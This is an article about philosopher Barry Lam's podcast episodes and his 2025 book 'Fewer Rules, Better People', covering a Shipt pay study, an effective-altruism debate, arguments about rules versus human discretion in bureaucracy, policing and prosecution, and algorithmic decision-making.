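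Dan Calacci, then a PhD student at MIT, built a text-message chatbot that read workers' pay records and gathered them in a database, which eventually held 6,503 records from 213 workers. Calacci compared their pay with what the old formula would have paid for the same work. According to *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, published by the labor group Coworker.org, 41% were earning less. That figure is a poor guide to Shipt's whole workforce, because the workers volunteered their records and those with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. It is still good evidence that the change reduced some workers' pay.

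In the episode, the political philosopher Daniel Halliday distinguishes wage labor from freelance labor and explains why he finds the biggest gig companies morally suspect. Lam explains in Hi-Phi Nation's *Some backstory to Episode 4* (2023) that he found the story through Lazar, who had asked him to help run a competition for stories about technology ethics. Lam picked it as the winner and pitched it to other media organizations, and *Radiolab* ran a shorter version.

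Hi-Phi Nation's *Effective Altruism and its Critics* (2023) is mainly about charity, but it also mentions the possibility of AI escaping human control. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In the episode, a man called Curtis has set aside a large sum to donate, and the guests try to persuade him to support different causes. Some argue for saving the most lives anywhere in the world, some for giving locally, and some for preventing human extinction from pandemics, nuclear war or an AI takeover.

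Lazar argues against giving a large share to that last cause. According to MINT Research's *Seth Lazar on Hi-Phi Nation Podcast*, he thinks that we can't know where the next threat to humanity's existence will come from, and that it isn't clear donations would help prevent it. He would rather fund causes that let people choose for themselves how to live.

Curtis's second reason is stronger than his first. People can be unsure which threat will come next and still think some are likelier than others, and they insure their houses without knowing whether to expect a fire or a flood. But insurance is worth buying only if it would pay out. If nobody can say how a donation would make a takeover less likely, Curtis has a reason to send the money somewhere else, however bad a takeover would be. To change his mind, someone would have to point to particular work that lowers the risk.

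## Lam's book on rules and human discretion

Lam's first book grew out of the podcast's season on crime and punishment. He told *Examining Ethics*, the Prindle Institute's podcast, that people in the criminal justice system cared less about the questions philosophers ask than about discretion, including the power to set a rule aside. Mathes (2025) reports in the Riverside news story *Barry Lam and his book "Fewer Rules; Better People"* that Lam went out with a police officer and shadowed a district attorney for a week.

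Norton published Lam's *Fewer Rules, Better People: The Case for Discretion* in the United States on 11 February 2025, according to Kirkus Reviews, which found the book's argument convincing. The title is a little misleading because, as Mathes points out, Lam argues less for fewer rules than for more latitude in applying them.

Lam argues against legalism, the view that following the rules should be the default and that discretion is at best a necessary evil. He thinks justice requires discretion, and that complex rules are the necessary evil because the people in charge are imperfect. Kevin Corcoran quotes Lam's definition of legalism in a series of posts for Econlib, an economics site, which explains the argument in detail before criticizing it.

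### The case for legalism

Lam starts with the other side's arguments, the main one in the Western tradition being fairness. Similar cases should be treated alike, so an official who enforces a rule against one person and lets another off is being unjust. Lam gives an example from sport, where a referee can't award 12 points for a touchdown just because it looked especially difficult.

Han Fei, a Chinese philosopher of the third century BC, was more worried about mediocrity. Most people are middling at most things, and he thought this was as true of kings and judges as of workers. A state that depends on wise officials will fail when it runs out of them, so it should depend on rules that mediocre people can follow. When something goes wrong, it should look for a better rule.

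According to Corcoran, Lam finds the two arguments powerful together but rejects their conclusion. On fairness, he replies that rules are arbitrary too. A voting age of 18 excludes some mature 17-year-olds and admits some immature 55-year-olds. Under a mandatory ten-year drug sentence, a cartel's courier gets the same punishment as someone who let a boyfriend put something in their luggage.

These examples show that rules and officials can both be unfair, but not which is worse. A voting age excludes some teenagers who could vote responsibly, but nobody singles them out, while a prejudiced official can misjudge the same group every time. Lam would still rather rely on officials, because he thinks that education can improve their judgment and that a bad rule can be fixed only with another rule.

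Lam argues, against Han Fei, that legalism causes mediocrity. He says that standardized food, homes and essay grading are passable at best, and that people who only look up answers never practice judgment. That may be true, but Han Fei could reply that most officials would still be mediocre after practice. In April 2025, in Philosophy Talk's radio discussion *Are Rules Meant to Be Broken?*, Lam said he was more optimistic than Han Fei. He added that his proposals would keep detailed rules for people who never improve.

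### Why rules keep growing

Lam thinks legalism has spread less because of these arguments than because of how organizations develop. He describes this development in two "laws of bureaudynamics": rules and their administration become more complex over time, and pressure to remove discretion is far greater than pressure to grant it.

He saw the process at home when his six-year-old daughter took on her first chore. The rule was "Darcy empties the dishwasher", and she pointed out that it had no deadline. Lam gave her an hour from the end of the cycle, then added exceptions for school, bedtime and Girl Scouts. When she started the job and got distracted, he added a time limit for finishing. The rule eventually grew to a page, so he replaced it with an instruction to empty the dishwasher "within a reasonable time".

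Detail can still give a rule what philosophers of law call guidance value, by telling people how to comply, and process value, by telling enforcers when someone has broken it. A rule can have one without the other. Corcoran repeats Lam's example of a city that forbids noise more than five decibels above the surrounding level. Few residents own a decibel meter or know what five decibels sounds like, so the rule hardly guides them, but an officer with a meter can show them that they have broken it.

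Lam attributes both laws to mistrust. Lawmakers expect citizens to look for loopholes, and citizens expect officials to abuse vague powers. A state could tell people never to drive faster than is safe, but drivers wouldn't trust the police to judge what was safe. Trust is easier to lose than to regain, so one scandal can make an institution legalistic, while reform may take generations. Lam complained to *Examining Ethics* that the regulations in a college syllabus, including a policy on ChatGPT, are now longer than the reading list.

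"Laws" is too strong a word for this, because some rules do get simpler, as Lam's own dishwasher rule did. Publishers Weekly's review of *Fewer Rules, Better People* (2025) called the argument "mostly anecdotal". Corcoran cites a busy junction in the Dutch town of Drachten where an engineer removed the traffic lights. Crashes fell from nine a year in the four years before the redesign to one a year in the two years after, though the engineer also put in a roundabout, which may explain much of the improvement. Lam needs such exceptions, because his proposals would be hopeless if rules never became simpler.

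### The coffee order

In Lam's best-known example, a woman hosting a 9:30 roundtable had to order coffee through her institution's approved vendor, which didn't take orders until 10:00. The vendor got its own coffee from a Starbucks around the corner. She asked to buy directly from that Starbucks, but an administrator refused because it was against the rules.

Lam thinks the problem goes beyond coffee, because the administrator has stopped asking what the rule is for. His "by-the-book bureaucrat" fears blame and is relieved when a decision isn't theirs to make. Such people don't know what to do in situations the rules don't cover, and they can act unjustly while staying within the law. Officials who see that a rule is wrong may also lie to get around it. One chapter is called "Mandates and the normalization of lying", and according to Norton's page for the UK paperback, Lam argues that mandatory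 arrests and sentences "institutionalise lying".

Lam thinks legalism also harms the people who obey the rules. He wants his daughter to feed her rabbits because they depend on her. Severe penalties might get the rabbits fed more reliably, but she would be acting out of fear.

In its review of Lam's *Fewer Rules, Better People* (2025), The Economist objects to his claim that the by-the-book bureaucrat is "no less to be feared" than the tyrant, arguing that Stalin was far more fearsome than someone who makes you wait for coffee. It also says Lam often ignores why people make rules. He complains that his daughter had trouble getting a second vaccine dose because there was no record of the first, but The Economist argues that a health system that didn't require records would soon face lawsuits.

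One of Corcoran's readers asked whether the coffee rule might exist because a rich donor wanted the institution to buy from his daughter's struggling business without her knowing he was helping. Corcoran replied that an administrator who knew this would be following the spirit of the rule by enforcing it. But if the donor wanted secrecy, the administrator might not know, and could then lose the institution its donor by waiving the rule because that seemed sensible.

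Corcoran's main theoretical complaint, which raises the same difficulty, is that Lam misses the economist Friedrich Hayek's distinction between law, which grows out of custom without anyone designing it, and legislation, which people write to achieve a purpose. Hayek thought there were good reasons to follow some customary rules even if nobody could say what the rules were for. Lam tells people to look for the reason behind a rule, and without Hayek's distinction, readers might apply this advice to customs that have no stated reason.

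Corcoran also offers the defense that Lam is writing about bureaucratic rules, which people do write for a purpose. That seems a good enough answer for a catering policy, though Corcoran notes that Lam doesn't make it himself. The administrator still needs some way to find out what the purpose was. In other respects, Corcoran thinks Lam is close to Hayek, because both want decisions made by people who know the local circumstances.

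### Police and prosecutors

The book opens with Joey, a teenager from a poor trailer community in Dover Plains, New York. He stole bread, peanut butter and milk to feed himself, his mother and his four-year-old brother. The officer who caught him persuaded the shopkeeper not to press charges if Joey did some work for the shop. The shopkeeper liked the arrangement and told Joey to come back and sweep up in exchange for food. Lam points out that this broke child labor laws, so letting it continue required further discretion.

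Lam admits that another officer might have chosen badly, but he thinks mandates have a worse record. Starting in the 1980s, many places required police to make an arrest when called to a domestic violence case. Lam told Philosophy Talk that officers ended up arresting one or both people, that many more women went to jail, and that victims fared worse. However, reformers had wanted mandatory arrest partly because officers were using their discretion to do nothing, so this history also counts against discretion.

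Both interviewers asked Lam about racial bias. He shares the concern, but says the alternative to discretion is a mandate, and he can't see what mandate would help. He doubts anyone would want an order to arrest 30% fewer black people. He would rather show officers their own records. He says that if officers in a department average two arrests a year for resisting arrest and one has 23, something is wrong, and that officers who won't change should lose their jobs. He also wants more training than the six months Los Angeles police get, and criticizes departments that use tickets to raise money.

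A rule can limit discretion without dictating every decision. In 2024, San Francisco adopted a measure to stop police from pulling drivers over for a missing license plate or a broken tail-light. Supporters said it would reduce racial bias by removing an opportunity for it. The Economist points out that officers often make these stops because they suspect something more serious. Prejudice can influence those suspicions, so the measure's value depends partly on how often they are right. Lam's general argument can't establish how often that is, but police might find out from the records he wants them to examine.

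Lam mainly wants officials to be free to show mercy, not to punish people who have broken no law. But almost everyone breaks some law, so this limit protects people less than it seems to. Lam wants New York police to be able to ticket some jaywalkers without ticketing all of them, which also lets an officer single out someone they dislike. *Are we all hypocrites about the rule of law* (Blog of the APA, 2025) considers a prosecutor who charges a local celebrity with a minor crime to help win re-election, so that he can go on sparing children criminal records they don't deserve. The essay argues that a reason from outside the law isn't automatically illegitimate, and that the moral principles behind it matter.

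Lam also discusses progressive prosecutors such as Chesa Boudin, whom San Francisco elected in 2019 and recalled in 2022. Corcoran thinks Boudin is a bad example of discretion because he imposed blanket policies on the prosecutors under him, which left them less freedom to judge individual cases. Corcoran concludes that discretion suits people who deal with individual cases, while those higher up should follow rules, because more people need to predict what they will do and their mistakes cause more damage.

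### What Lam would change

Lam says he doesn't want to "smash the regulatory state". Corcoran lists his seven proposals:

1. Every mandate should allow exceptions.
2. People should accept some vague rules, such as "do chores in a timely way", even though they will argue about what the rules mean.
3. Institutions should periodically restore discretion, for example by giving more to officers with no complaints of excessive force.
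4. Every enforcer should have a discretionary budget, a limited number of judgment calls that grows if they use them well.
5. Officials should have moral frameworks for their decisions, and the public should be able to know what they are.
6. Ethics boards should review decisions, and institutions should be able to remove people who repeatedly make serious moral errors.
7. Officials should have regular training based on the best evidence.

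Lam uses doctors as an example of how the budget might work. In the United States, doctors may prescribe a drug for a condition that regulators haven't approved it for. He accepts that this freedom may have contributed to the opioid epidemic, but thinks a ban would stop doctors from helping patients when they have good evidence. He suggests allowing new doctors perhaps five or ten such prescriptions a year, and more as their judgment improves.

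Ray Briggs, one of *Philosophy Talk*'s hosts, pointed out that some jobs need strict rules, such as the standard alphabet pilots use over the radio. Lam agreed that this was probably right and said specialists should decide where discretion belongs. Publishers Weekly complains that he never satisfactorily defines discretion or explains how a society would identify people wise enough to use it. His budget is a partial answer, since officials would earn trust through their record, but someone would still have to judge that record.

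Corcoran asks why the ethics boards wouldn't become legalistic themselves, as many of the boards that approve medical research have. He finds no answer in the book. The boards could also make officials more timid. If the boards punish bad exceptions but not needless refusals, the coffee administrator's safest choice is still to say no. Lam would let people challenge a refusal by pointing to the exception clause, but that helps only if the boards also treat needless refusals as mistakes.

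### Algorithms as the end point of legalism

Lam applies the argument to AI in *Fewer Rules, Better People* (2025), which a library record shows has a chapter called "The coming of the robot rulers". According to Mathes, his examples include software that grades essays, approves loans and scores people's risk of committing crimes. Lam warns that removing human judgment will increase suffering and perpetuate arbitrariness.

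Lam's strongest criticism is of deep learning, in which a computer fits a vast equation to past examples. He says a programmer could show the equation, but it would be too long to read, and nobody could say anything about it except that it fits past verdicts best. He calls such rules "the logical endpoint of the proliferation of rules", because nobody understands the rules they are governed by. In the passages Corcoran quotes, Lam compares AI to the by-the-book bureaucrat, who can't say why a rule is right and only insists that it is the rule.

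But legalists have their own reasons to object to deep learning. They want people to know in advance what a rule requires, and people can't learn that from an equation they can't read. Unlike a mandatory sentence, a system trained on past verdicts can take many details of a case into account, and in some ways it resembles a judge with wide discretion who never gives reasons.

The criticism also doesn't apply to every algorithm. Some of the bail formulas Lam covered in 2019 were tables of points that anyone could read, so the problem with them is that they allow no exceptions. Chatbots can now explain a grade in plain English, although the explanation may not reflect how they arrived at the grade.

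Lam accepts some automation. He told Philosophy Talk that machines might be better at calling balls and strikes in baseball, and that automated line calls make tennis more consistent. He wouldn't want machines to call fouls or decide whether a pitcher hit a batter on purpose. In tennis, players must replay a serve that touches the net and lands in, and sensors now detect contact too slight for anyone to see. According to Corcoran, Lam thinks officials should sometimes ignore such a touch, because enforcing the rule then does nothing for the game.

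Lam also discussed how AI affects decision-making on Overthink's *Episode 129* (2025), with Ellie Anderson and David Peña-Guzmán, the philosophers from his Replika episode.

Theosophy Forward's *Fewer Rules (In the Light of Theosophy)* summarizes a January 2025 *Psychology Today* article by Devon Frye in which Lam acknowledged that automating pretrial decisions is one way to respond to biased judges. But he said properly educated human judgment would always be better than automation, even with the same results, and that a world where only algorithms judged people could be hollow.

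More accurate software wouldn't answer that objection, because it isn't about accuracy. A defendant might well value a hearing from someone who can understand their reasons and answer for the decision, but they might value their freedom more if the judge would jail them and the algorithm would let them go. Lam's claim about equal results doesn't settle how many worse decisions would be acceptable in order to keep a human judge.
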